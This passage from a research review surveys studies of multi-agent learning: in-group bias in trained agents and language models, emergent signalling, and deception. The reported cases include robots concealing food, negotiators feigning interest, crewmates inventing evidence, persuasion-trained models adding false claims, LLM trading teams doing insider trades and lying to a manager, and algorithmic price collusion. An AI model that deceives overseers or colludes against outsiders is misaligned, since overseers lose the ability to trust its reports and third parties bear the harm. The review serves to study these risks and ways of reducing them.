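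The agents' task here was to exploit outsiders, so their success at it doesn't show that training went wrong. The concern is how they would later treat outsiders who aren't opponents. "Help my team" and "harm everyone else" earn the same reward when every outsider is an opponent, so we can't tell from these contests which one the agents learned. If the contests included bystanders whose welfare didn't affect the score, agents would earn no reward for harming them, but they would earn none for helping them either.

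### Alliances without assigned teams

When three or more players compete for one prize, two of them can often gain by joining forces against the rest. Edward Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind studied this in 2020 with a game in which each player starts with chips of one colour and has to give each chip to another player or throw it away. The player who ends up with the most chips from others wins, and tied players share the win.

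In a three-player example, Alice, Bob and Carol have one chip each, and Carol throws hers away. If Alice and Bob swap chips, each gets half a win. If they throw theirs away too, all three tie and get a third each. But if Alice gives Bob her chip and Bob throws his away, Bob wins outright and Alice gets nothing. In the notation of the prisoner's dilemma, $T = 1$, $R = 1/2$, $P = 1/3$ and $S = 0$, so both greed and fear discourage the swap. As expected, ordinary learners failed to form alliances, but they succeeded once Hughes and colleagues let them make binding contracts with one another.

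A contract solves Alice and Bob's problem but cuts Carol's share from a third to nothing. The alliance is collusion by this report's definition, although the game's rules allow it. A developer who measured only whether pairs of agents kept their agreements would see a clear improvement.

Also in 2020, Bowen Baker of OpenAI trained agents that formed teams without contracts. During training, each agent's reward included randomly chosen shares of the others' rewards, and agents had only uncertain information about who had a stake in whose rewards. They therefore benefited from working out, from behaviour, which agents were on their side. When they later played social dilemmas with ordinary selfish rewards, they returned favours, responded to reputation and formed teams.

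Much simpler agents can also divide into groups. Gray, Rand and colleagues simulated identical agents in *The Emergence of "Us and Them" in 80 Lines of Code*. Using only reciprocity and transitivity (treating a friend's friend as a friend), the agents formed groups that cooperated internally and defected against outsiders. Group membership raised the agents' payoffs. Removing names and labels from a system may therefore not prevent factions if agents can remember who helped them.

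### Preferring one's own colour

Agents can also come to prefer insiders when doing so earns them nothing. In *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior*, Köster, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2025) trained eight red and eight blue agents, each with its own network starting from random weights. The agents collected coloured resources and could then interact in pairs, which earned more the more similar their collections were. An agent's own colour had no effect on the reward.

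Some games included only agents of one colour. Others mixed the two, in proportions that ranged across conditions from eight of one colour and none of the other to four of each. The default mix was six and two, which works out to about 21% of an agent's co-players over all of training coming from the other group. To measure bias, Köster and colleagues regularly copied the agents, stopped the copies from learning, and offered each copy a choice between a motionless red agent and a motionless blue one.

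The agents preferred partners of their own colour. If they never met the other group, this bias reached its maximum and stayed there, but with any mixing it declined over time. The bias was smaller when the groups mixed more and when they were similar shades of purple. The agents learned that familiar-looking partners led to reward before they learned the same about unfamiliar ones.

Only rewarding contact reduced the bias. When a wall separated the groups but let them see each other, the bias remained very high. In a layout where agents could usually interact only with the other colour, the bias disappeared except when the groups never mixed.

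In another experiment, one member of each group was a bad partner, because interacting with it froze both agents for longer. A single distinctive pixel identified each agent. When the delay was moderate, agents learned to avoid the bad partner in their own group but often failed to pick out the one in the other group. Training runs with a larger gap between these two abilities also had more group bias overall (a correlation of about 0.6 across 13 runs). One bad outsider could apparently damage the reputation of all the others simply because agents had too little experience with outsiders to tell them apart.

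This bias differs from the favouritism that the Price equation describes. Since colour had no effect on reward, a preference for one's own colour gave no lasting advantage, and more experience tended to remove it. The experiment also measured only whom an agent approached, so it doesn't show that agents would give up reward to harm the other group.

The fading depended on favourable conditions, however. Köster and colleagues made contact with outsiders as rewarding as contact with insiders, and agents could not exclude anyone permanently. An agent whose private code earns it 24 points with its own kind but 2.5 with strangers would learn to avoid strangers if it could choose its partners, and would then never get the practice it needed to do better with them. Other agents' bias can also limit contact between groups. When Köster and colleagues placed an agent trained with equal exposure to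 both colours among biased agents, it still ended up interacting more with its own colour.

### When exploiting outsiders pays

Selection can make favouritism permanent if helping lowers the helper's payoff and outsiders help unconditionally. Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod simulated this in 2006 with simple agents that live on a grid and carry one of four visible labels. Each agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma with each neighbour, in which helping lowers its payoff by $c = 0.01$ and being helped raises it by $b = 0.03$. An agent's chance of copying itself into an empty neighbouring cell is 0.12 plus its payoffs.

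Each agent follows one of four strategies. "Humanitarians" help everyone, "ethnocentrics" help only agents with their own label, selfish agents help nobody, and "traitors" help only agents with a different label. By the end of the original runs, about 75% of agents were ethnocentric, 15% humanitarian, 8% selfish and 2% traitors.

The reason is clearest at the border between two clusters. Suppose each agent there has three neighbours with its own label and strategy, and one from the other cluster.

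| Clusters that meet | First agent's chance of copying itself | Second agent's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian and humanitarian | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Ethnocentric and humanitarian | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Selfish and humanitarian | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Ethnocentric and ethnocentric | 0.18 | 0.18 |

An ethnocentric agent gains $3 \times 0.02$ from its own group and another 0.03 from the humanitarian across the border, which loses 0.01 and gets nothing back. Ethnocentrics therefore take over the empty cells along the border. Selfish agents exploit the same neighbour but do badly, because they also refuse to help their own kind. When the simulation left out ethnocentrics, humanitarians easily dominated selfish agents. Although ethnocentrism was the winning strategy, a world of ethnocentrics alone supported fewer agents (1,615) than a world of humanitarians alone (1,707).

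Ethnocentrics don't have this advantage until the clusters meet. In 50 later runs, humanitarians and ethnocentrics each led early in 16, and the other 18 were close. Ethnocentrics pulled ahead by around the 300th cycle, as the world filled up and about a fifth of encounters were with outsiders. An evaluation that stopped before then would often have shown humanitarians ahead.

The result also depends on labels predicting strategy. An agent has no direct information about its partner's strategy, so it relies on members of a group tending to share one (Kaznatcheev and Shultz, 2011). Members of a group tend to share a strategy in this model because copies appear next to their parents. In models without this local structure, ethnocentric cooperation has needed a large number of labels and special assumptions about mutation. If any agent could display any label, or if developers shuffled labels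 between policies, a shared label would no longer indicate that a partner also helps its own group.

Hammond and Axelrod's agents also have no memory, so outsiders can't retaliate. Suppose that when an agent refuses to help a neighbour, the neighbour refuses in return with probability $p$. The first agent keeps $c$ but loses $pb$ on average, so it gains only if $p < c/b$. With these payoffs, a one-in-three chance of retaliation cancels the gain. Opponent-shaping agents learned to use this threat of retaliation, which protects only outsiders that can respond.

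Memory doesn't always lead to fairness between groups, though. In a large set of evolutionary simulations, neither repeated dealings within groups nor competition between groups alone reliably sustained cooperation, even among insiders. Repeated dealings failed once the simulation allowed "ambiguous" strategies, which give a bit more than a stingy partner and a bit less than a generous one. Competition between groups worked only under a narrow set of conditions, including low migration and contests whose outcomes closely reflected each group's resources.

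In simulations, combining repeated interaction with competition between groups often produced far more cooperation than the sum of their separate effects. The surviving strategies responded to the behaviour of both insiders and outsiders, but they escalated cooperation with insiders and scaled it back with outsiders. People in Papua New Guinea behaved the same way in an accompanying experiment. Agents that work together repeatedly while their team competes with others would face both pressures. The simulations copied strategies over generations and did not train neural networks, so they suggest a risk for such training but do not establish how large it is.

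### Group labels in language models

Language models discriminate by meaningless labels even without any such history. In *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, Lee (2026) placed 20 agents running on the same model in a simulated social setting. Each had a personality and one of two invented group names, Kappa or Tilon. On each of 500 turns, an agent met another at random and chose to compliment it, cooperate, stay neutral, gossip, criticise or offer an alliance. Lee ran this 20 times for each of six models with 7 to 12 billion parameters.

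All six models favoured insiders when the prompts showed the target's group name, and none did when it was hidden. In one Qwen3 run, a Kappa agent described as "diplomatic and fair" met a Tilon and then another Kappa. It trusted both equally, but gave the Tilon a neutral greeting and the Kappa a compliment. Showing the group names only twice per turn still produced 34% to 80% of the full effect.

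In the summary, Lee reports that the models treated the groups differently by 5 to 16 percentage points. That range matches the results for five of the models when agents could cooperate or offer alliances only twice in every ten of their turns. OLMo hardly discriminated under that limit. With the names visible and no such limit, the largest gap in how often a model chose an action ranged from about 6 points for OLMo to 30 for Qwen3. The limit did not increase average bias in any model, although theories of human conflict predict that it might.

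The agents withheld warmth from outsiders but did not noticeably increase their criticism or gossip, so counting each kind of action without recording its target would not have revealed the bias. Small differences also accumulated, and after 500 turns trust in insiders exceeded trust in outsiders by 0.014 to 0.100 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was still growing, but that growth depends partly on Lee's rules, under which a compliment raised trust on both sides. The scenario may also have led the models to act like people at a party, and Lee did not test more abstract actions.

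Group labels affect factual judgments too. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) gave 12 open models questions with one correct answer, along with the same wrong answer from seven supposed peers, and measured how often a model switched to the peers' answer. The peers were labeled as AI or human, as members of the model's own family or another, or simply as Blue or Green.

| Who gave the wrong answer | Models followed it when answering directly | Models followed it when reasoning first |
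|---|---|---|
| Peers with no stated group | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Peers from the model's own group | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Peers from another group | 7.6% | 5.6% |

The drop for outsiders was largest with the meaningless Blue and Green labels, where models answering directly followed the wrong majority only 4.2% of the time. A human majority produced no clear drop compared with unlabelled peers. Models that ignored a wrong majority of outsiders were not checking the answer more carefully. When an outsider gave the correct answer against a wrong majority of insiders, models followed the majority even more often, 21.4% of the time.

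Reasoning before acting removed most of these differences. That is encouraging because current models often do this, but it doesn't settle how such models would treat insiders in Lee's setting. Lee's agents gave a one-sentence reason for each action and still discriminated, sometimes mentioning the groups by name.

### Human text or training among agents

Human text is the more likely source of this bias in the language models tested so far. The best evidence comes from base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. Tiancheng Hu and colleagues gave 77 models sentence openings such as "We are" to complete, as Neuroscience News reported in *AI Mirrors Human Bias*. Nearly all the base models clearly favoured the in-group, but only some of the models with later tuning did. If later training were the main cause, the bias should be more common in the tuned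 models. Savcisens (2025), in *Large language models act as if they are part of a group*, also attributes the bias to the training data.

Lee reaches the same conclusion but could not test it, because base models can't reliably follow the simulation's format. Completing a sentence is also different from choosing whom to help. The comparison therefore makes human text a probable source of the behaviour in Lee's agents, but doesn't rule out a contribution from later training.

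Interaction can add biases even when no model's weights change. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) found that interaction among language models can magnify individual biases, create new ones or overturn a model's preferences, depending in unexpected ways on the size of the group. Language models can also form new stereotypes of whole groups from a few early observations, and an incentive to explore reduces the resulting inequality. Similarly, the red and blue agents needed more contact with outsiders before they stopped avoiding them.

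In *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026) modelled what happens once some agents are biased. Their simulated agents learned opinions from one another and came to trust those who agreed with them. Even without group bias, the population could split into two camps unrelated to the agents' group labels. Adding agents that perceived more agreement in messages from their own group could align the camps with the labels, depending on how strong the bias was and how many agents had it. Because the model assumes the initial bias, it is evidence about how bias spreads, not where it comes from.

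Multi-agent training could still plausibly give future systems a bias toward their own group. Köster and colleagues' agents were not trained on text, yet they developed a preference for their own colour from unequal experience alone. A language model that trains mostly with its own copies would have the same unequal experience, in addition to any bias it learned from text. To separate the effects of text and multi-agent training, a developer could run label tests on the same model before and after training one version only with copies of itself and another with equally rewarding partners from other groups. If text is the main source, both versions should show the bias before multi-agent training, and retesting the second version should show whether training with mixed partners can remove it.

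## Communication channels: honest signals, silence and deception

The Hanabi agents with private codes shared a score, so training rewarded them for helping each other. When a sender and a receiver have different goals, training can also reward silence or false messages.

### How a signal gets a meaning

Many experiments on learned communication build on a signalling game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (2024) uses as its basic example a version in which a sender sees an object and sends a message, and a receiver then picks from several objects. The messages have no meaning at the start, and both agents earn reward if the receiver picks the object the sender saw.

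Suppose food is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the sender can flash a red or a blue light. By chance, an untrained sender flashes red in 60% of episodes when the food is on the left, and blue in 60% of episodes when it is on the right. A receiver that goes left on red and right on blue then finds the food 60% of the time, while one that does the opposite finds it 40% of the time. Training therefore moves the receiver towards going left on red. As the receiver does this more reliably, the sender gets more reward for flashing red when the food is on the left, so its updates strengthen the same pairing. If the untrained sender had happened to favour blue when the food was on the left, blue would have come to mean "left".

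*Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* points out that a signal and the response to it have to develop together, and that either one alone may be useless or even harmful. The receiver gains nothing by watching a sender that signals at random, and the sender has no reason to signal informatively if the receiver isn't watching. Game theorists call this a "babbling equilibrium", and according to *Nash Codes for Noisy Channels* (2012), every game between a sender and a receiver has one. Agents can therefore fail to start communicating even when both would benefit.

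### How much honesty a conflict of interest allows

In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a sender can credibly communicate through "cheap talk", meaning messages that are free to send, don't commit the sender to anything and can't be checked.

In a simple example, a worker agent knows how many hours a job needs, and every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. A manager agent decides how many hours to allow. The manager wants to allow exactly what the job needs, but the worker wants 10 hours more. Exact reports from the worker can't last, because if the manager believed them, the worker would add 10 to each one, the manager would learn to subtract 10, and the worker would start adding 20.

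Honest reporting can last if the reports are vaguer. Suppose the worker says only "small" for jobs under 30 hours and "large" for the rest. The manager's best reply is the middle of the reported range, which is 15 hours for "small" and 65 for "large". For a 30-hour job, the worker wants 40 hours, which is equally far from 15 and 65. For any shorter job, 15 is closer to what the worker wants, and for any longer job, 65 is closer. The worker therefore has no reason to lie about which group a job belongs to.

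If the worker wants $b$ extra hours, the dividing line between "small" and "large" jobs falls at $50 - 2b$. At $b = 25$ the line reaches zero, so no job counts as "small".

| Extra hours the worker wants | Most informative reports that can last |
|---|---|
| 0 | The exact number of hours |
| 5 | "Under 13", "13 to 47" or "over 47" |
| 10 | "Under 30" or "over 30" |
| 25 or more | None, so the manager always allows 50 hours |

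Honesty declines in steps as interests diverge, and it disappears well before the two sides are completely opposed. The table gives an upper limit on communication between players who have already worked out each other's strategies. Learning agents may communicate less, because babbling is stable in every row. They may also exceed the limit until the sender learns to exploit the receiver's trust.

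The result covers only the two agents that use the channel. Sellers that use messages to fix prices can be entirely honest with each other, because their customers pay the higher prices.

### Robots that learned to hide food

In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) followed this process starting from random behaviour. They simulated robots in a 3 × 3 metre arena with a food source and a poison source near opposite corners. Both sources gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the coloured paper underneath. A robot gained a point for each unit of time near the food and lost one for each unit near the poison. It could also emit blue light, which the others could see.

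Each generation had 100 groups of 10 robots. Mitri and colleagues took the best 20% of robots, recombined and mutated the 33 "genes" that set their neural connections, and randomly assigned the offspring to new groups, so robots were no more closely related to their groupmates than to other robots. They ran the process for 500 generations and repeated it 20 times. Only eight robots could fit around the food at once, so a robot that attracted others risked losing its place.

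In a first experiment, the robots had no control over their lights, which came on half the time at random. Once robots learned to find the food and stay there, the crowd made that corner bluer than the rest of the arena. After the ninth generation, robots were reliably drawn to blue light, which now indicated where the food was even though no robot had been selected to signal. This is one way out of the babbling stalemate, because the response can develop before any robot signals deliberately.

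Mitri and colleagues then let the robots' use of their lights evolve. The information the lights carried about the food rose until generation 16, then fell steeply until generation 46 as robots evolved to turn their lights off near the food. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up there, but 11.2% still lit up there more than half the time, and robots on average remained slightly attracted to blue light.

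The robots did not stop signalling entirely because hiding became less beneficial. As blue light became less informative, robots responded less to it, so a robot that lit up near food attracted fewer rivals and lost less. In terms of Price's equation, the covariance between hiding and fitness shrank towards zero, and mutation was then enough to keep some robots signalling. When Mitri and colleagues cut the mutation rate a hundredfold for the second half of a run, robots emitted light near food a third less often. But the amount of information did not fall, because these robots were also better at finding food and more of them gathered there.

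These robots concealed information without sending false signals. Earlier robots from the same line of research also evolved deceptive strategies. *After 150 years of watching*, a paper on using robots to study animal behaviour, treats this as evidence that deception can arise in very simple systems. A signal is deceptive in this functional sense if it leads others to act in ways that benefit the sender and harm themselves. The sender doesn't need to intend to deceive, and a network with 33 connection weights could hardly form such an intention.

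### Free talk in negotiations

In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) had two neural networks negotiate how to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Neither knew what the items were worth to the other. They took turns proposing a division until one accepted the other's latest proposal. If time ran out first, both got nothing.

Agents in the experiment could communicate through two channels. The first let them see each other's proposals, which were binding if accepted. The second let them send strings of symbols that had no built-in meaning and were not binding. When the first channel was closed, agents still made proposals, but the other side couldn't see them. "Selfish" agents were rewarded only for their own items, and "prosocial" agents for the total value that both received.

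| Agents | No channel | Free symbols only | Free symbols and visible proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Prosocial | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

The numbers are shares of the highest possible joint reward. Selfish agents gained nothing from the free symbols. They mostly repeated a single symbol and took turns taking all the items. They learned to divide the pool fairly evenly only when they could see each other's proposals, which committed the sender to something.

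Prosocial agents did use the symbols. Cao and colleagues trained a classifier to guess each agent's hidden values from the messages. For prosocial pairs, it was right 81% of the time about the second agent but only 26% about the first, compared with 20% by chance. One agent had become the speaker and the other the listener. The contrast between 0.75 and 0.99 overstates the value of communication, since prosocial agents already reached 0.95 without a channel.

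*Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) shows that agents can learn to communicate without fully cooperating. A sender and a receiver played a game in which the experimenters could adjust the conflict of interest. With ordinary learning algorithms, the agents communicated even when they were partly in competition, in proportion to how far their interests overlapped. This is much closer to what Crawford and Sobel's result predicts than Cao and colleagues' conclusion that cooperation is necessary for language to emerge. The paper also shows that in Cao and colleagues' negotiation game, communication emerged only if both agents benefited from it, and that competing agents communicated successfully after a slight change to the game.

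The 2021 paper also distinguishes communication from manipulation. A receiver that acts on a message may end up worse off than if it had ignored the channel, so evidence that messages change behaviour doesn't show that both sides benefit.

### Messages with no effect

Some messages that look like communication don't change the receiver's behaviour. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, trained agents on simple games in which each could send a message before acting. The messages had no influence on the other agent, even though they predicted what the sender would do next and an observer would naturally have taken them for announcements of its plans. The link between a sender's messages and its actions was a by-product of the task and the design of the network.

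Lowe and colleagues therefore separate "positive signalling", where messages depend on what the sender sees or does, from "positive listening", where messages change what the receiver does. Most of the measures then in use detected only signalling. One of them, speaker consistency, calculates how much a message $m$ reveals about the sender's own next action $a$:

$$\sum_{a,m} p(a,m)\,\log \frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}$$

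If a sender truthfully announces its action, "left" or "right", and chooses each half the time, the mutual information between its messages and its actions is one bit, the highest possible value for two actions, even if the receiver ignores every message. To measure listening, Lowe and colleagues apply the same formula to the receiver's action, but they hold the situation fixed and vary the message themselves. If the receiver does the same thing whatever the message, the result is zero.

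Comparing messages with the receiver's actions over many games can also lead to the opposite error, missing communication that does occur. Suppose the payoffs change every round, so that the best reply to "left" is sometimes left and sometimes right. A receiver that uses every message perfectly will then show no correlation on average. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey of the field, also treats causal influence as the test of whether agents communicate.

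The robot experiment passes this kind of test because Mitri and colleagues placed robots near a stationary one that was emitting blue light and recorded whether they approached. Errors in either direction matter for a developer monitoring a group of agents, who may suspect a code that does nothing or overlook a channel that carries all the coordination but shows no correlation.

### Feigned interest in a negotiation

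Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, started with English rather than having agents invent a language, as Cao and colleagues' agents had to. They collected 5,808 negotiations in which pairs of people divided books, hats and balls, with different hidden values for each person. They trained a network to imitate these conversations, but it was too willing to compromise. They then improved it with reinforcement learning against a fixed copy of the imitator, and had it plan ahead by simulating how the conversation might continue after each of ten possible replies.

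The improved agents sometimes pretended to want an item that was worthless to them so that they could later "concede" it. For example, an agent for which only the balls have value might demand the hats as well, then give them up in return for all the balls. Nobody had programmed this tactic. Lewis and colleagues note that people in their data were generally honest, so an agent that imitates them would rarely choose a deceptive message, but one that picks whatever leads to the best deal may choose it anyway.

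"Deal or No Deal?" reports examples of feigning rather than a rate, so it's unclear how much reinforcement learning contributed compared with planning, or how much of the agents' success came from deception. That success also didn't carry over to negotiations with people. Against an agent trained only to imitate human negotiators, the agent with both reinforcement learning and planning averaged 8.3 points out of 10, compared with 5.4 for another imitator. Against people it averaged 4.6, slightly below the imitator's 4.7. It got better terms than the imitator when it reached a deal with a person, but it did so in only 57.2% of negotiations, compared with the imitator's 76.5%. People often refused to give in to pressure that had worked on the imitator it practised against.

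Reward can also discourage deception. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) uses the same game, among others, to study how language models mislead a partner about what they value, and applies reinforcement learning over whole conversations to reduce this deception.

### Accusations in a social deduction game

In a social deduction game, some players have to deceive the others, who try to identify them. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on a version of *Among Us*. Four crewmates do tasks in a small grid of rooms while one imposter tries to kill them. When someone reports a body, the survivors discuss what they saw and vote to eject a suspect.

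Winning or losing a whole game gives an agent very little information about which of its remarks helped, so Sarkar and colleagues added two training signals. For listening, they trained crewmates to predict the imposter's identity after each message, using the correct answer. For speaking, they rewarded a crewmate for the change its message produced in the group's beliefs:

$$r = B_{\text{after}} - B_{\text{before}}$$

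Here $B$ is the sum of each living crewmate's probability of voting for the real imposter. If three crewmates' probabilities are 20%, 30% and 40% before a message and 50% each afterwards, $B$ rises from 0.9 to 1.5 and the speaker receives a reward of 0.6. Imposters received the opposite reward.

Crewmates trained this way won twice as often as those trained only on the game's result. Most of the gain came from listening, and the speaking reward added a little more. Against imposters that kept adapting, the crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56%.

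The crewmates learned to accuse suspects directly and to support their accusations with observations, such as which player had just left the room containing the body. Sometimes they made the evidence up. The speaking reward helps explain this because it measures a message's causal influence, which Lowe and colleagues recommend for detecting communication, but not whether the message is true. An invented sighting that turns the group against the real imposter earns the same reward as a genuine one. The crewmates' shared goal therefore did not guarantee that they would be honest about the evidence.

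This habit may have partly predated training, since the untrained model also invented things, though in a rambling and unfocused way. Sarkar and colleagues describe the lies but don't count them. Similarly, the imposters learned to copy the crewmates' style and accuse someone else, but untrained imposters already did this to a lesser extent when they faced strong crewmates, probably by imitating earlier messages in the discussion.

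Here too, crewmates that all learned at the same time sometimes stopped talking altogether, then voted out the only player who spoke. They won nearly every game this way against imposters that didn't know the convention. It was a private code like those in Hanabi, but it penalized strangers more harshly, since an honest crewmate from another training run would have been ejected for speaking. Sarkar and colleagues prevented it by freezing one crewmate's policy, so the others had to play with one that would not follow the convention.

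### Competing for an audience

Companies have an obvious reason to train models on what persuades people. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) simulated this with two open models of about 8 billion parameters, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles. They wrote two versions of each text, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini with different personalities, said what they thought and chose the version they preferred.

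El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the version that most of the audience had chosen. In a second method, "text feedback", the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. Afterwards, another language model checked new messages against the source material for false or harmful content. The table shows the results for text feedback.

| Task | Model | Audience preferred it to the untrained model | False claims before training | False claims after training |
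|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Five of the six rates rose, even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour also increased in both models. The one rate that fell was for Llama on social media, which became more popular while making fewer false claims, so popularity and accuracy don't always conflict.

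El and Zou's summary gives relative changes, which sound more dramatic than the absolute ones: 14.0% more deceptive marketing for a 6.3% gain in sales, 22.3% more disinformation for a 4.9% gain in votes, and 188.6% more disinformation for a 7.5% gain in engagement. Only the last pair comes from a single trained model. The two sales figures come from different training methods, and the two election figures from different models. The share of sales pitches that were misleading rose by about a third of a percentage point. That is a small change for one pitch, but a company may send out millions, which would mean thousands more misleading pitches.

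The persuasion worked on people as well as on the simulated audience. El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions, and participants chose the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%.

It is less certain that the false claims themselves persuaded the audience. The audience saw only the messages, so an appealing invention could win as easily as an appealing fact. But the audience may have preferred vivid, specific writing that happened to contain more errors. The errors would then be a by-product of selection, like the floppy ears that appeared when Belyaev bred foxes for tameness. Training a model on randomly chosen messages would help to show how many errors come from fine-tuning in general. Comparing how often audiences choose true and false versions of the same pitch would test whether the false claims themselves earn reward.

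The audience, played by GPT-4o mini, also never learned, and was as trusting of the last pitch as of the first. Mitri and colleagues' robots, by contrast, grew less responsive to blue light once it stopped being informative, which limited what any sender could gain. Real customers can return a product and warn others, so a model trained on repeat business might face a different pressure. The simulation is more realistic for voters and readers, who often find out late or never that they were misled.

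### Deception that a situation brings out

El and Zou kept the task the same and changed the model's weights, so the rise in false claims must come from training. In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead put the same models into different situations and looked at how often the models deceived.

Onyame and colleagues had seven open models manage a simulated investment portfolio and gave them a tip about a merger that was not yet public. Trading on the tip would be insider trading, and no prompt told the models to use it or hide it. In some runs, a single agent handled everything. In others, one agent gathered information, a second recommended a strategy, and a third made the trade and reported to a manager, who then asked directly whether the third agent had known about the merger. The experiment covered four sets of instructions, from ethical to ruthless, and five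 kinds of pressure, with 100 runs of each combination. Another language model judged the results.

| Outcome | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Hid the real reason in its report, if it traded | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Kept up the deception when asked, if it hid the reason | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| All of these, as a share of all runs | 31.0% | 62.2% |

Teams engaged in persistent deception twice as often as single agents, almost entirely because they were much more willing to make the trade (first row). Agents that made the trade almost always lied about it, with or without teammates, and teams were only slightly more likely to keep hiding it. The gap was widest when the organisation's survival was at stake, at 87% for teams and 36% for single agents.

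The division of roles could explain much of this. The first agent's job was to pass on relevant signals, including private ones, so the third agent received the tip as part of a colleague's work, with a recommendation. Each agent seemed to be doing its job. Having one agent play all three roles in turn would show whether the extra trades come from the roles or from the presence of other agents. Onyame and colleagues also found shared cover stories in the transcripts, which suggests some real coordination. The agents were quite open with one another and deceived the manager, as we would expect from Crawford and Sobel's theory, since the agents shared a goal and the manager could stop them.

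The doubling shows that testing a model alone can badly underestimate what it will do in a team. It isn't evidence that multi-agent training makes models deceptive, because the models had the same weights in both settings. Lewis and colleagues' negotiators and El and Zou's copywriters are better evidence about training, because they were trained with rewards on the tasks in which they misled others. The two kinds of deception could also strengthen each other. If a developer rewarded these trading teams for profit, the runs with an insider trade would tend to earn more, and training would reinforce all the behavior in those runs, including the lie to the manager.

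Fine-tuning did reduce the deception. Onyame and colleagues first trained models on general examples of honesty, none involving insider trading. Persistent deception fell from 31% to 16% for single agents and from 62% to 30% for teams. Again, this was mostly because the models made the illegal trade less often. Teams made it in 37% of runs instead of 68%, but still lied persistently after about four in five of those trades.

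Their full method, PACT, adds a second stage. The smallest model in each family, after its own honesty training, becomes a fixed teacher. A student model, often a much larger one, writes its own answers to a new set of honesty prompts. At each token, training compares the student's probabilities for the next token, $\pi_\theta$, with the teacher's, $\pi_w$, and reduces the difference

$$D = \sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid s)}{\pi_w(v \mid s)}$$

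where $s$ is the text so far and $v$ ranges over all possible next tokens. The sum is large when the student favours a token that the teacher considers unlikely, so the student gets a correction at the point where its own answer begins to turn dishonest. Ordinary fine-tuning only shows it honest answers that someone else wrote, and may never cover the situations it gets itself into.

With PACT, persistent deception fell to 6% for single agents and 15% for teams. General ability declined little, by at most 3.2 percentage points on any of three standard tests. When the organisation's survival was threatened, however, teams still deceived persistently in 28% of runs. In one setting, where the risk of getting caught was high, a small Llama model in a team traded on the tip slightly more often after PACT than after the first stage alone.

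It is encouraging that general honesty training carried over to the insider trading test, but the two were more alike than they sound. Some of the honesty examples taught models to admit earlier dishonesty when asked, which is what the manager's question tests. None of the honesty training involved teammates or rewarded profit. We don't yet know whether honesty learned this way would survive later training in which a team earned more by deceiving.

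## Repeated markets: how agents learn to collude

Collusion is cooperation that harms someone outside the group. Sellers that stop undercutting each other cooperate much like players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but their customers pay more as a result. Training agents to reciprocate in one setting can therefore lead them to form a cartel in another. Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements, so sellers that reach high prices without communicating may not break it.

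### Two sellers that learn by trial and error

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) put pairs of pricing algorithms in a simulated market. In every round, both sellers set their prices simultaneously. Their products differ slightly, so the cheaper seller attracts many of the other's customers but not all. Each unit costs 1 to make. The competitive price, at which neither seller could earn more in a single round by changing its price alone, is 1.47. A monopolist owning both sellers would charge 1.92.

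The table gives one seller's profit per round in a market of 100 potential customers. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer used this scale when they gave language models the same game in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024).

| Situation | Seller's price | Rival's price | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.29 |
| Both charge the monopoly price | 1.92 | 1.92 | 33.75 |
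| Seller undercuts its rival | 1.66 | 1.92 | 41.17 |
| Rival undercuts the seller | 1.92 | 1.66 | 20.08 |

When the price rises from the competitive level to the monopoly level, the two sellers together gain 22.9. Their customers lose 38.8, according to the standard formula for this kind of demand.

Calvano and colleagues' algorithms used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each kept a table in which the entry $Q(s,a)$ estimated the total future profit from charging price $a$ after the pair of prices $s$ in the previous round. With 15 possible prices there are 225 such pairs, so the table had 3,375 entries. After each round, the algorithm updated the one entry it had just used:

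$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

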